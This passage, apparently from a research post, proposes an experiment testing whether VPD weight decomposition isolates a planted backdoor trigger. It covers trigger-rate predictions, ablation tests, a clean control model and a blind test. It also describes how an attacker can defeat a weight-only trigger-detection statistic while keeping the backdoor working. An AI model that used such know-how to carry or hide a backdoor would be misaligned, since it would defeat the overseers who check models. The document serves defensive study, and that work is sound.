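No published study appears to have decomposed the weights of a language model with a planted trigger and compared the results with and without the trigger in the decomposition data. That experiment would address the question more directly than any of the results above.

There is some evidence that a trigger can be found from weights alone, without any data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that needs only a fine-tuned model's weights and ranks one of the trigger phrase's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. An attacker can defeat it by freezing the part of the model that the statistic scans and filling it with other weights, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16 models without weakening the backdoor. The method does not divide the weights into mechanisms, but it would make a good baseline, since a decomposition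 adds little if it misses a trigger token that a simple statistic finds.

The Gaperon models, which have planted triggers that make them switch languages, are natural subjects for a later experiment because Kulumba and colleagues have already traced one of the triggers. But the smallest has 1 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as the four-layer model that VPD decomposed. A first test could use that four-layer model, trained again with a trigger in its training data. A pilot could use the smaller model, trained on simple stories, that Bushnaq and colleagues also mention decomposing. The trigger should be a phrase of ordinary words, not a single rare token, because VPD does not decompose the embedding matrix.

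The decomposition dataset would then contain the trigger at different rates, starting from zero. For each rate, the table gives a prediction and the expected number of times the trigger appears in a run as long as VPD's. The predictions follow from the losses and the learning rate, and nobody has tested them.

| Rate of the trigger | Expected appearances | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Scattered or absorbed, depending on the random seed |
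| One in a billion | 13 | Much the same as at zero |
| One in 100 million | 131 | Uncertain |
| One in 10 million | 1,311 | Partly isolated, but in subcomponents that count as dead |
| One in a million | 13,107 | Isolated, close to the threshold for counting as alive |
| One in 100,000 | 131,072 | Isolated and alive |

Because the usual threshold would hide some successes, the experimenters should define the remainder at every rate as Δ plus all subcomponents with an importance of about zero on text without the trigger. They could then test each decomposition on prompts that contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger works on 98 per cent of prompts. If it still works on 98 per cent after they remove the remainder from a matrix that the trigger circuit is known to use, the subcomponents for ordinary text have absorbed that matrix's share of the circuit. If it works on only 5 per cent, the remainder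 contains something the trigger needs. They would next remove the subcomponents in the remainder one at a time. If removing one of them also reduced the figure to about 5 per cent, that would mean VPD had isolated the mechanism in that matrix. If no single removal reduced it below 90 per cent, that would mean VPD had scattered the mechanism's weights.

The experimenters need to do this for each matrix separately. A trigger circuit runs as steps in sequence, and removing any step stops it. If VPD isolated one subcomponent in an early layer but absorbed the rest, ablating that subcomponent could make the whole circuit look recovered. Ablation is also a safer measure than checking which subcomponents respond to the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of the Gaperon triggers with sparse autoencoders, warns that a highly selective feature may respond to the trigger text or only track an output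 language the model has already chosen.

A second model, trained in the same way but without the trigger, would serve as a control. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses a suitable design, comparing how strongly a clean and a poisoned model each favour the attacker's output on ordinary and triggered inputs. If a Latin phrase raises the score for French by 1 in the clean model and by 9 in the poisoned one, only the difference of 8 is due to the planted mechanism, and the experimenters should judge recovery by that difference.

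The two models would also allow a blind test. Analysts would receive decompositions of both, made without any triggered text, and would have to say which model has the backdoor and what phrase activates it. If they found equally suspicious subcomponents in the clean model, finding such subcomponents would not be a useful warning of a backdoor. Measuring each rate would require several random seeds, because two VPD runs on the same model can differ a lot.

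Another dataset worth including would contain every word of the trigger often but never the full phrase. If the planted circuit works like Gaperon's, this dataset would activate most of the circuit's early weights, and would show whether VPD can isolate the step that joins the words when only that step is never activated.
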